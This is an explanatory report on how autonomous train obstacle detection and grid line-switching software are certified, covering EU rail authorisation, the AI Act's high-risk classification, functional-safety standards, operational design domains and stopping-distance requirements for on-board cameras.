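# Certifying that autonomous systems in railways and power grids sense and decide well enough

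## What has to be approved, by whom, and against which standards

Safety rules for railways and electricity grids assume that a trained person is at the controls. A train driver watches the line ahead and brakes, and a control-room operator reads the state of the network and switches lines in or out. When software takes over either job, somebody has to show beforehand that it senses enough of its surroundings, and decides well enough on what it senses, for the public to depend on it. In European rail, a public body then grants or refuses an authorisation. Grids have no single decision like this. The evidence comes partly from laboratory tests of equipment, partly from audits of the company that runs the network and, in the European Union, partly from compliance with a law on artificial intelligence whose relevant chapter starts to apply in December 2027.

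A driverless regional train running at 120 km/h on an open line may encounter a person on the track. In a transmission control room, a program may open and close high-voltage lines without asking the operator. Both systems have to pass two tests. Sensing sufficiency means that the inputs contain the information needed for the decision, accurately enough and in time. Decision sufficiency means that the action is safe given those inputs and their uncertainty.

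Sensing and deciding can each fail alone. Braking at 0.8 metres per second squared, the train needs about 700 metres to stop. If fog hides the person until the train is 150 metres away, the train will hit them however good its braking logic is. If instead the sensors detect an upright shape near the rails at 900 metres, with moderate confidence, but the software doesn't brake until its confidence rises at 500 metres, the sensors 
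provided the information in time and the software's rule for acting on it was wrong.

The grid program can go wrong in the same two ways. A circuit breaker's reported position may be out of date, so the program treats a dead line as live and makes a switch that would have been harmless if the line were live. Or the program may decide badly even though every measurement is right. For example, three identical parallel lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts, might share a flow of 900 megawatts when the program opens one of them to ease a problem elsewhere. The other two now carry 450 each and neither is overloaded, but if either one trips, the last line has to take all 900. That breaks the basic rule of grid operation, N-1 security, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single element, such as a line or a generator. Engineers call such a loss a contingency.

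### Grades of automation and rates of failure

Rail has a settled scale for automation. At grade of automation (GoA) 1, a driver drives, with technical protection against passing signals or speeding. At GoA 2, the system drives between stations while the driver stays in the cab and watches. At GoA 3 there is no driver, but staff remain on board, and at GoA 4 there may be no staff on board at all. The step from GoA 2 to GoA 3 is the hard one for obstacle detection, because there is no longer anyone at the front of the train to watch the track. Thomas and Conrad (2025) write in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that from GoA 3 on, on-board systems must take over all of the driver's tasks, and that watching the track is among the central ones. Engineers use machine learning (ML) for this because it is hard to write explicit rules for what a person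 or a fallen tree looks like.

Rail also has an established scale for how often a safety function may fail. The tolerable hazard rate (THR) is the highest rate of dangerous failures, per hour and per function, that the railway accepts. The safety integrity level (SIL) is a class from 1 to 4 tied to that rate. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives the bands in the first two columns below. The third column converts them to years of continuous operation.

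| SIL | THR per hour and per function | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking (which stops two trains from getting conflicting routes) and the control of the speed profile are SIL 4, and vehicle door management is SIL 3.

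The same authors, who all work for the train manufacturer Alstom, observe that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy and that this falls far short of such rates. The conclusion is fair, but accuracy is measured per image or case and a hazard rate per hour, so converting one to the other requires knowing how often the situation arises. If a person stands in front of a given train once in 1,000 hours and the system misses one such person in a hundred, it misses people at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is just outside the loosest band in the table. If people appear ten times as often, the rate rises to 10⁻⁴ per hour.

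All of this evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rail engineers have written safety cases for decades, and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, uses the same approach.

### The rail route

Obstacles account for over 83% of significant accidents on European railways and over 99% of casualties, almost 1,000 deaths a year, according to *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues, 2022). Nearly all of the dead are people struck while on the track or users of level crossings. Rosić and colleagues found no specific requirement for an obstacle detection device in the EU directives on interoperability (2016/797) and safety (2016/798), the technical specifications beneath them or the national rules. They found only a general duty to ensure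 that a new system leaves the railway at least as safe as it already is.

In EU railways, a company that proposes a change uses the common safety method for risk assessment to show that the risks are acceptable. The company first describes the change and judges whether it is significant for safety. Replacing the driver's eyes with sensors clearly is. The company then lists the hazards and justifies the remaining risk of each one by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use (the reference system), or estimating the risk explicitly and comparing it with a target. An independent assessment body reviews the work and writes a report. The authorising body, which is either the European Union Agency for Railways or a national safety authority depending on where the train will run, considers that report when making its decision.

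All three ways have problems for the regional train. Thomas and Conrad know of no generally accepted code of practice for safety-critical machine learning, in rail or any other industry. This rules out the first way, though selected rules might support an explicit estimate.

It is hard to choose a suitable reference system. Driverless metros are the obvious candidate, but they run in a protected environment, so only some of their safety objectives apply to an open line. The other candidate is the human driver, but estimates of driver performance differ widely. A simple assumption from human-reliability work, one error in 1,000 hours, would set a demanding target for the machine. Yet according to a 2024 analysis cited by Thomas and Conrad, drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility, because they see the obstacle too late or the train cannot stop. A machine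 could therefore match the driver and still fail to avoid most of these collisions. A regulator could lawfully accept that, but would find it hard to justify after someone was killed.

Rosić and colleagues still favour the comparison with the driver because the law points to the existing level of safety, but they acknowledge that nobody has defined how to measure that level. Accident statistics leave out the occasions when a driver braked in time or when luck prevented an accident. To see how much these statistics miss, they surveyed 68 Serbian train drivers with an average of almost 22 years' experience. The drivers recalled 53 collisions with people, including suicides, and 255 near misses. At level crossings, they recalled 69 collisions and 217 near misses. Many of these figures are estimates from memory, so the ratios are rough, but a baseline taken from accident records alone would clearly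 miss most of the encounters that show how well drivers perform.

Most current work goes into the remaining option, explicit estimation, but the published targets still diverge. Thomas and Conrad report one detailed analysis of automated driving functions that arrived at SIL 1 for some and, in exceptional cases, SIL 3, while the German research project safe.trAIn works with a 1% chance of failure each time the function has to act. Rosić and colleagues want the device to have at least the same SIL as other on-board control and signalling equipment, which for speed supervision can mean SIL 4. The targets differ partly because they cover different things. The SIL requirement from Rosić and colleagues covers technical failures, such as a processor crash or a broken cable, and for the function itself they ask only that it match the driver. A camera system can meet a strict target for hardware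 failures and still overlook a person in dark clothing while working exactly as built. An assessor who sees "SIL 3" in an application should ask whether it covers technical failures or how well the function performs.

Three European standards set out the engineering requirements. EN 50126 covers how to specify and demonstrate reliability, availability, maintainability and safety over a system's life. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems and their safety case, and EN 50716, from 2023, covers the software. Annex C of EN 50716 mentions AI, but only in the abstract. Thomas and Conrad note that the standard gives no guidance on when a developer may use AI, within what limits, or how to certify the result. Its ordinary methods also fit learned models poorly. Software testers usually show that their tests have exercised the code, but a neural network's code has such a simple structure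 that one random input can run most of it. The network's behaviour depends on millions of trained values, which no engineer can trace back to a written requirement.

In the United States, many Federal Railroad Administration rules assume that a train has a crew, so a company that wants to run without one petitions for waivers from the rules that stand in its way. The agency publishes the petition, takes comments, and may grant it, usually with conditions, if the waiver is in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety. This can get a developer onto real track sooner, where it can collect data while operating under restrictions. But a waiver only determines which rules the company may set aside on a given line. Unlike the European process, which has its own gaps, it does not require anyone to make a complete argument that the train senses and decides well enough.

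### The grid route

No authority licenses a grid controller the way a rail authority authorises a train. The line-switching program meets several partial checks instead.

Type tests are the oldest form of approval. A manufacturer sends a sample of a device, such as a protection relay (which disconnects a faulty line), to a laboratory, which feeds it specified currents and voltages and measures whether it trips correctly and fast enough. This works well for a device with one narrow job, but it gives little evidence about a program whose right answer depends on the state of the whole network.

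Grid reliability standards bind the companies that run the network. In North America, utilities must meet mandatory standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, and auditors check their records. EU rules on system operation, including N-1, bind transmission operators. If the program switches a line and leaves the grid one failure away from overload, the operating company has broken the rule, regardless of what the vendor promised. Companies therefore have good reason to test such software thoroughly, but each decides how to do so, and no outside body has to approve the result. North American rules require control-room operators to earn a personal certificate by examination, but have no equivalent requirement for a program that takes over part of their job.

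The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, comes closest to filling the gap. It classifies AI systems by risk and sets demanding requirements for high-risk ones, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation and record keeping. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, covers AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity.

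Even the vendor of a high-risk grid controller assesses its own product. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that the requirement for an outside assessment body under Annex III currently applies only to biometric systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the controller is high-risk only if a member state has designated the company using it as a critical entity. The same program could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission operator and unregulated at a small distributor. Vendors need not know which customers hold the designation, so the Commission expects buyers to write compliance into their contracts.

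The 2026 amendment also delayed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include grid software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and if one unit is lawfully in service by that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A vendor that installs its first line-switching controller in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that design without meeting the high-risk requirements. The main exception is for systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

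The same Act applies differently to trains. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that many railway applications are high-risk and therefore face strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. A learned obstacle detector is high-risk, but the Act's detailed requirements do not apply to it directly, because rail interoperability law is listed in Section B of Annex I. Those requirements are to be introduced later through rail legislation. In 2026, a train builder therefore has no detailed AI Act requirements to meet directly, and rail authorisation remains the approval it needs.

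### The dispute over safety components

The Act's high-risk duties apply to the grid's line-switching program if it is a "safety component". Otherwise, hardly any of the Act applies to it.

In its July 2025 response to the Commission's consultation, Eurelectric (2025), the association of the European electricity industry, asked for the high-risk class to cover only AI that directly affects safety components in electricity supply, and to leave out "supportive or peripheral algorithms". It argued that documentation and logging could undermine the business case for useful tools, and that some companies might switch off working algorithms because they lack the staff to do the paperwork. By contrast, the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* reports that stakeholders and researchers often call the definition of this class too narrow, because it may leave out promising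 uses such as managing customers' demand.

The Commission's draft of May 2026 is closer to the industry's position. An AI system counts only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting dangerous conditions, preventing or limiting physical harm, or supervising another safety system. Tools that inform, support or optimise are excluded. Assessors should also consider whether an independent backup would prevent the harm anyway.

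In electricity, it can be hard to tell which AI systems count as high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, the Commission's page of worked examples, classes an AI system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. It is hard to see how a vendor could tell which description fits its product. The page also classes a system that forecasts grid imbalances as not high-risk. It accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability, but treats the link to harm as indirect.

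With most of the excluded tools, a person decides whether to act on the output. An outage-warning tool, for example, is excluded because it "does not act on itself". Agrell's *Lessons from applying the EU AI Act to an industrial application* describes the same reasoning. Eight experts at the assurance firm DNV classified the firm's own product, which monitors medium-voltage cables for faults and weak spots, and concluded that it is not high-risk because it only advises. They added that the result depends on that use. If the product were connected to a circuit breaker, it would have to be analysed again.

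None of the Service Desk's electricity examples is a program that switches lines on its own, so whether the running case qualifies depends on the legal text. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The European Union added that systems used solely for performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, in aspects unrelated to safety, do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

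A controller that switches lines to prevent dangerous overloads meets the first limb of the law. If the vendor sells it as a way to cut congestion costs instead, the Commission's draft, which predates the amendment and classifies systems by protective function, appears to exclude it as optimisation. The second limb concerns the consequences of a switching error. The protection relays that the vendor will cite as a safeguard disconnect an overloaded line before it is damaged, but this pushes the line's flow onto its neighbours and can turn a local error into a blackout. The classification therefore depends on whether losing supply to a region endangers health and safety. That is difficult to deny when hospitals, home ventilators and traffic signals rely on the supply, so a company planning such a controller would be wise to treat it as high-risk. The Commission could settle the matter in its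 final guidelines, which the Florence School of Regulation expects by the end of 2026.

### Standards for AI inside safety functions

Whatever the legal class, engineers in both sectors need a standard that describes how to build AI into a safety function and what evidence to collect, but so far they have only a guidance document and a draft.

The guidance document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, January 2024). It is a technical report, which provides information but contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. It distinguishes AI used inside a safety function, AI that controls equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, and AI used as a tool to design and develop safety functions. The regional train belongs in the first category, because no conventional device on board can recognise a person. The grid program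 can belong in the second if a separate, conventionally written checker tests every proposed switch against N-1 and blocks those that fail. This is much easier to justify, provided the checker gets correct measurements. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, the report also acknowledges the limits of traditional software assurance for learned models and recommends safeguards in the architecture and monitoring during operation.

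The successor, TS 22440, is to turn this into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's project page for Part 1, lists requirements for all three uses and states that engineers should apply them together with existing functional safety standards, so Part 1 would supplement EN 50129 and EN 50716. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues still describe the specification as under development. Even when published, it would be a technical specification, a step below a full international standard, and the rail sector would have to decide whether it counts as a code of practice under the common safety method. If it did, the first of the three ways of accepting risk would become available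 for learned perception.

### What railways use AI for today

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reported in September 2026 that railways were using AI only for functions that are not safety-critical. They said it was not used for obstacle detection, for example, because lives are at stake. A manufacturer that wants to sell such systems has little reason to understate their progress.

Known deployments support this statement. In 2022 Rosić and colleagues found GoA 4 only on metros and on mining lines through uninhabited areas. These railways can run without a driver because barriers or remoteness keep people off the track, and their safety depends on conventional signalling and train protection. The Alstom paper lists different kinds of applications: neural networks that help maintenance staff judge the condition of track circuits and point machines, image analysis that finds defects in wheel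 treads, and recognition of wayside signals.

The claim holds for machine learning, but it is too broad if AI has its legal meaning. The EU's list of AI types for assessment bodies includes expert systems, and the same paper mentions one for interlocking, a set of explicit rules that auditors can read, as an example of how regulated areas handle models that make decisions.

Second, whether a model is "not safety-critical" depends on the other checks in place. Errors by a model that detects worn wheels are harmless only as long as people still inspect the wheels on the old schedule. If a railway lengthens the inspection interval because the model has performed well, the old inspections are no longer there to catch a crack the model misses. The model has then become safety-critical, even though its code hasn't changed.

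## Writing down the conditions in which the system may operate

A test result holds only for the conditions of the test. If an obstacle detector finds every dummy on a dry track in June, that is little evidence of how it will perform on a wet evening in November. The developer therefore has to write down the conditions the system is meant for, called the operational design domain (ODD), before anyone sets sensing requirements or plans tests.

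Some ODDs are very short. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Its experts limited the image brightness, the rotation angle (30 degrees either way) and the displacement of the workpiece (up to 5 millimetres). A factory can hold all three steady. A railway can choose the line and the speed, but it can't control the weather or keep out every trespasser.

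The car industry's standard, ISO 34503, separates the operational design domain (ODD) from the "target operational domain". *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024) explains that the second term means the real conditions a system may meet, including those it was not designed for. If a line gets snow on ten days a year and the ODD excludes snow, the railway needs a fallback for those days.

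### The rail specification

Rail had no common format for an operational design domain (ODD) until May 2025, when DIN, the German standards institute, published DIN DKE SPEC 99004, *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail*. It grew out of the safe.trAIn project, which studied a driverless regional train. The *Safe.trAIn* page by Fraunhofer IKS, the research institute that chaired the work, quotes the definition of an ODD as the operating conditions in which an AI system or one of its features is designed to function, "including all entities relevant for the AI system". The phrase covers people, animals and vehicles as well as track and weather.

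The core of the document is a taxonomy, a tree of conditions that could matter to an automated train. Its main branches are scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The project's final report, *safe.trAIn*, by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, distinguishes this taxonomy from an ODD description, which fills in the values for one system. For example, a taxonomy might list rain in millimetres per hour, and a description might give its range as "up to 10".

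Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon want another branch for operational conditions, because an automated train takes over tasks that a car doesn't have, such as supervising doors or coupling to wagons. Without that branch, a system designed only to drive between stations could look equally suitable for shunting.

The specification has less authority than a full standard. According to the business plan published by DIN (2024), a consortium including Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and TÜV Rheinland wrote it without issuing a draft for public comment. Its scope excludes the ODD of any particular line, methods for assessing an ODD, and requirements for the ODD of safety functions such as detecting people in a hazardous area, even though obstacle detection is its first example use case. A developer can use its vocabulary to describe a person detector's ODD, but can't cite it as proof that the ODD is adequate.

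The specification also sets out a lifecycle, in phases numbered 0 to 10, which closely follows the rail standard EN 50126. Louhichi and Sassi (2023), in *New definition and specification of Operational Design Condition for autonomous railway system*, had already worked out what happens to an ODD along a similar path, using a light rural train called Draisy as their case. Together they give roughly this sequence:

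1. The developer describes what the train is for and selects the attributes that matter on its line (phases 1 and 2).
2. Safety engineers list the hazards and set a tolerable hazard rate for each (phase 3). Conditions under which the risk is acceptable go into the ODD. If a risk stays too high, Louhichi and Sassi collect the conditions behind it in a "sub-ODD" and look for a remedy in the design.
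3. The engineers write system requirements (phase 4), then check in the opposite direction. They start from the ODD, go through the ways each safety function can fail, and see whether a hazard appears that depends on a condition the ODD leaves out.
4. They settle and reduce the attributes (phase 5) and write the hardware and software requirements (phase 6). Every component has to work in the conditions that the ODD allows for the whole train. An ODD that permits heavy rain is no use if the lidar tolerates only drizzle.
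5. During design (phase 7), they plan how to balance the training data across the ODD, and how to test, operate, monitor and deploy the system.
6. Validation, deployment and operation follow (phases 8 to 10). Hazards that emerge in service go back to the risk analysis.

Suppose the analysis in step 2 finds that running at 120 km/h in fog is too dangerous. Adding a radar might reduce the risk enough. If it doesn't, the permitted speed in fog has to be lower.

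The monitoring plan in step 5 adds sensing requirements. A limit in the ODD protects people only if the train, or someone in contact with it, can tell when conditions have passed that limit. The train therefore needs sensors for these conditions as well as for obstacles.

### A sample ODD for the regional train

The values below are illustrative. The last column shows what the train would need in order to detect that it has left the permitted range.

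| Branch | Attribute | Permitted range | How the train finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Line | One surveyed regional line, main tracks only | Position compared with an on-board map |
| Scenery | Downhill gradient | Up to 10 metres per kilometre | Map |
| Scenery | Level crossings | Only those with barriers and remote status reports | Radio message from the crossing |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 300 metres | Visibility sensors on the train and beside the line |
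| Environment | Rain and snow | Rain up to 10 mm per hour, no snow | Rain sensor and weather service |
| Environment | Light | Day and night, except low sun ahead during rain | Clock, heading and rain sensor |
| Environment | Rail adhesion | Enough to brake at 0.8 m/s² on level track | Wheel-slide data, including from earlier trains |
| Dynamic | Train speed | Up to 120 km/h if visibility is at least 1,000 metres, otherwise up to 60 km/h | Speed and visibility sensors |
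| Dynamic | People and animals | Adults, children, wheelchair users, cyclists, deer, cattle | No direct measurement |
| Dynamic | Vehicles and objects | Road vehicles, fallen trees, objects over 50 cm | No direct measurement |

The rows depend on each other. On the steepest permitted gradient, with two seconds to detect and react, the train needs about 860 metres to stop from 120 km/h and about 230 metres from 60 km/h. Both distances are within the visibility limits. If someone raised the permitted gradient to 25 metres per kilometre, the stopping distance from 120 km/h would grow to about 1,070 metres. Each row would still look reasonable by itself, but the ODD would allow the train to run too fast to stop within the distance it can see.

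Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon would probably object to the speed of 120 km/h. They consider on-board perception applicable only to trains running on sight, or in special cases such as entering a station, because trains take so long to brake. The speed row can stay only if the sensors' range covers the braking distance at that speed.

Some operating limits are harder to monitor. When a camera detects no obstacle in fog, the track may be clear or the fog may be hiding something, so the train needs a separate measure of visibility. A train can detect poor adhesion only when it brakes, which is late, so it also needs data from earlier trains.

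The last two rows are the worst, because no instrument measures whether an object is missing from a list. The safe.trAIn team built a tool for this called PROWL. It learns what each listed kind of object looks like from five to ten example pictures, then marks any part of a new image that resembles none of them. Weiß and colleagues report that, on images from a test railway with objects added artificially, it marked a shopping trolley on the track and a small signal between two tracks. The signal was genuine railway equipment that nobody had put on the list. These are individual examples and give no detection rate, but the second revealed a gap in the ODD.

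### Arguing that the ODD is complete and consistent

An assessor will ask how the developer knows that the ODD has no other gaps. Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024), in *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain*, point out that requirements, tests and the safety case all depend on the ODD, so a defect in it affects them all. In their approach, which they demonstrate on a fully automated rail system, the team gathers evidence that the ODD is complete and consistent while defining and maintaining it. They argue only for "sufficient" completeness, which is sensible because nobody can list everything that might turn up on a railway.

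The safe.trAIn report gives an example of such evidence. The team collected existing operational design domains (ODDs) from the car industry and formal descriptions of the railway, drafted a first version, took it to workshops with groups of experts and kept revising it with their representatives. Software then compared the result with other lists. Fraunhofer IKS's *Railway AI Systems* describes how the institute's tool translates the labels on training images into ODD terms and charts the overlaps and gaps. For example, the chart shows a gap if the ODD includes wheelchair users but no image has that label. The tool also stores rules as true-or-false statements and attributes as ranges, so a program can check a measured scene against them.

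This method can miss conditions nobody thought of. It looks for differences between two lists, so if neither the experts nor the people labelling the images considered a trampoline blown onto the track, the lists agree and the check passes. Even if the lists agreed on every attribute, the check wouldn't detect a dangerous combination like the steep gradient above unless someone had written a rule connecting gradient, speed and visibility.

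Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work the other way round and derive the ODD from records of operation. Each recorded state becomes an anchor point in a space with one axis per parameter, such as speed or altitude. Around each anchor they place a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state x, they combine the values of all N functions into one score, the affinity:

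α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two anchors contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. The developers set this threshold using held-back valid records, so that no more than a chosen share of similar states, say 10%, falls outside. If they have examples of states that must stay outside, they shrink the functions that contribute most to the affinity at those points until it is low enough.

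They tested this method on prototypes of an aircraft collision avoidance system whose correct ODD they already knew. More than 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the true ODD. But with the threshold set for a 10% loss, it recognised only 59% of the valid test states for the vertical part of the system and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recorded data did not cover large regions of the true ODD. For a safety case, rejecting valid states is better than accepting invalid ones, but it would still keep a train standing in many conditions the train could handle.

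The more serious weakness is that an ODD derived from operating records includes any unsafe conditions in those records, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge. Drivers on signalled lines, for example, often keep to full line speed in fog, because signals, rather than eyesight, keep trains apart. Years of such records would put "120 km/h at 150 metres' visibility" well inside the ODD of a train that has to stop for obstacles it detects. A parameter that nobody recorded, such as adhesion, would be missing from the ODD altogether.

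Christensen and colleagues present their method as support for expert work and as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case, which seems the right use. If records contain a state that the written ODD excludes, the experts have to decide whether they forgot that state or ruled it out on purpose. If the ODD permits a state that no record contains, the test team knows to investigate it.

### The objection that there are too many states

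If each of the ten attributes in the sample could take just four values, there would be 4¹⁰ combinations, slightly more than a million. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, cite this "state explosion" as a reason not to use ODDs in rail. They also object that the usual definition refers to conditions a system is "specifically designed" for, although trains are largely assembled from existing designs.

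One proposal replaces the operational design domain (ODD) with an operational domain model, a concept taken from Matt Osborne and Richard Hawkins. The model lists the potential hazards in a given area and suits systems that cannot leave that area. In the proposal's example, an ODD covers whether the system can operate in rain, in the dark, and in both at once, while the model lists only operation in rain and operation in the dark as requirements.

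The authors' proposal did not come from their data. The study consists of interviews with eight people recruited through ASLEF, the British train drivers' union: three drivers, two people who had designed routes, and three in training or union safety roles. Each interview took 45 to 75 minutes by video call and covered attitudes to safety and automation. The paper reports no comparison of the two kinds of description, and eight people recruited through one union are also not a representative sample of the industry.

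The interviews do support the idea that driving conditions are specific to a route. Two interviewees explained that a driver must know the signals, level crossings and station entry speeds kilometres before having to react to them. One of them, referring to the 2020 derailment near Stonehaven in Scotland, asked how often anyone checks a 120-year-old embankment that trains cross every day. In that accident, a train ran into debris from earthworks whose drain did not meet the design code. Hunter and colleagues think that detecting the debris early was impractical there. The written conditions for such a line should include that the drains have been inspected and work, even though the train will not sense this itself.

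In a later paper, *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, Hunter (2025) develops the route idea and treats a state machine as a simplified domain model. The train aims to stop when approaching a station and to maintain speed when approaching a green signal. Each stretch of line needs only a few such states because the railway is structured and repeatable.

A good defence of ODDs is that writing one does not require listing every combination of conditions. The sample ODD covers a million combinations in ten rows. The number of combinations becomes a problem in testing, and a domain model has the same problem. Louhichi and Sassi mention a sensor that low sun may blind at certain angles when there is rain. Under a model that lists sun and rain as separate requirements, a train that handles each alone would pass. Adding the combination to the model means counting combinations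 again. The assumption that the system can't leave its area also holds only in part, because the weather can change even though a train stays on its rails.

Developers can reduce the number of tests by dropping attributes that make no difference or by splitting the operational design domain into small test volumes. They should include embankments and drains, as Hunter and colleagues do, because a general taxonomy will not cover the hazards particular to one line.

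### What grids write down instead

Grid operators record the conditions that a grid must withstand in system operating limits and contingency lists, and do not usually write ODDs. The limits specify the current that each line can carry, the permitted voltages, and the flows beyond which generators could fall out of step with each other. A contingency list names the equipment losses to check against those limits. Control-room software simulates each loss in turn, and North American operators must ensure that the live grid is assessed this way at least every 30 minutes.

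European rules sort the list of contingencies by cause. An ordinary contingency is the loss of one element, and an exceptional one is the loss of several from a common cause, such as two circuits on the same tower. Several independent losses at once are "out of range", and operators need not secure the grid against them.

For the years ahead, North American planners follow the standard TPL-001. Every year they have to simulate their future grid under these categories of events:

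| Category | Event |
|---|---|
| P0 | No loss, normal operation |
| P1 | Loss of one element, such as a generator, line or transformer |
| P2 | Other single events, such as a fault on a busbar or inside a circuit breaker |
| P3 | Loss of a generator and, after operators have adjusted the grid, of another element |
| P4 | A fault during which a circuit breaker sticks |
| P5 | A fault during which a protection component without a backup fails |
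| P6 | Loss of a line, transformer or similar element and, after adjustments, of another |
| P7 | Loss of two circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a direct-current line |
| Extreme | For example, loss of a whole substation, of every line in a corridor, or of two power stations that share a gas pipeline |

If the simulated grid fails in any category from P0 to P7, the planner must produce a plan to correct the failure, although for some of the rarer events the plan may rely on cutting off customers. The grid need not withstand extreme events, but planners must study them, and if one would cause cascading failures, they must evaluate ways to make the event less likely or less harmful. A rail ODD has no comparable category. One would be useful for events such as a landslide at night, which a train can't be expected to survive unharmed but whose consequences someone should work out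 in advance.

A new version, TPL-001-6, passed its final ballot in July 2026. Before it takes effect, the board of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation has to adopt it, the federal energy regulator has to approve it, and utilities have to be given time to comply. Until then, utilities plan under TPL-001-5.1.

### Fixed ranges and recomputed limits

The event categories are fixed in writing, much like an ODD, but the operating limits change with the state of the grid. A switching program can change these limits itself, whereas a train's braking has no effect on the fog around it. Under N-1, the three parallel lines from the earlier example can share 1,000 megawatts while all are in service, but only 500 once the program opens one of them. If 900 megawatts are flowing, opening that line takes the flow from 100 megawatts below the limit to 400 above it. The program therefore has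 to check each switching action against the limit that will apply afterwards.

A fixed ODD is easier to approve because an assessor can read it, test against it and notice when someone changes it. However, its ranges must suit the worst permitted case, and they go out of date as trees grow and farmers open new crossings. Recomputed limits make better use of the equipment, since a power line can carry more on a cold, windy day, but assessors can't approve each limit in advance. They can approve the method of calculation and the measurements it uses. If a breaker's reported position is wrong, the software will calculate a limit for the wrong grid configuration.

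Louhichi and Sassi describe something similar for rail, a "restricted ODD" that changes during operation as the system degrades. If a long-range sensor fails, for instance, the permitted speed would drop. They also argue that an ODD alone doesn't guarantee safe use, because even when all the written conditions hold, the system can fail to perceive something or a person can misunderstand the system. So they propose a wider "operational design condition" that includes what the system and the people around it can do.

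Grid software has the same gap. Operating limits describe what the wires and generators can withstand, but don't cover the states in which the switching program makes good choices. A program trained on a grid with at most two lines out for maintenance may choose badly with five out, even if every flow is within its limit when the program starts. Its developer should write an ODD for the program as well, covering at least the number of outages, the range of demand and the quality of the incoming measurements, and leave the flow and voltage limits to be recomputed.

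## Setting the sensing requirement for a train

Railways have won approval for driverless trains mainly by keeping people off the track. Laporte, Posner and colleagues (2025) count more than 80 driverless metro lines in 48 cities, all on closed tracks. IEC 62267, the international safety standard for automated urban railways, lists supervising the track among the basic functions of a railway. A metro can largely do this with tunnels, fences and platform doors that open only when a train has stopped behind them.

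Rio Tinto's ore trains in Australia run at GoA 4 on a private line. According to Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, they need no obstacle detection because they cross only desert. But a photograph in Rosić (2024), *Development of a Methodology for Defining an Acceptable Level of Risk*, shows one of the trains passing a level crossing, so the line isn't sealed off.

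Germany's plans for driverless (GoA 4) regional trains on its open network include neither fenced routes nor platform doors, so the trains have to detect obstacles themselves.

### How far ahead the train must see

A train that has to stop for an obstacle must detect it at no less than its stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The table assumes two seconds to detect and react, and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the regional train's remaining deceleration on its steepest permitted gradient. The last column shows how a person half a metre wide would appear at that distance to a camera with a 10-degree view and 1,920 pixels across. At distance d, the camera's 1,920 pixels span a width of 2 × d × tan 5°, or about 0.175 × d.

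| Speed | Stopping distance | Width of a person in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 110 m | 50 pixels |
| 60 km/h | 230 m | 24 pixels |
| 80 km/h | 400 m | 14 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 610 m | 9 pixels |
| 120 km/h | 860 m | 6 pixels |
| 160 km/h | 1,500 m | 4 pixels |

Increasing a train's speed from 40 to 160 km/h makes its stopping distance almost 14 times as long, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At four pixels, a person looks much like a post. Engineers choosing sensors for German research trains set a rough recognition threshold of 32 pixels across a one-metre object, because standard training datasets use images 32 pixels wide. The camera in the table meets that threshold only out to about 340 metres, which is enough for a train to stop from 74 km/h.

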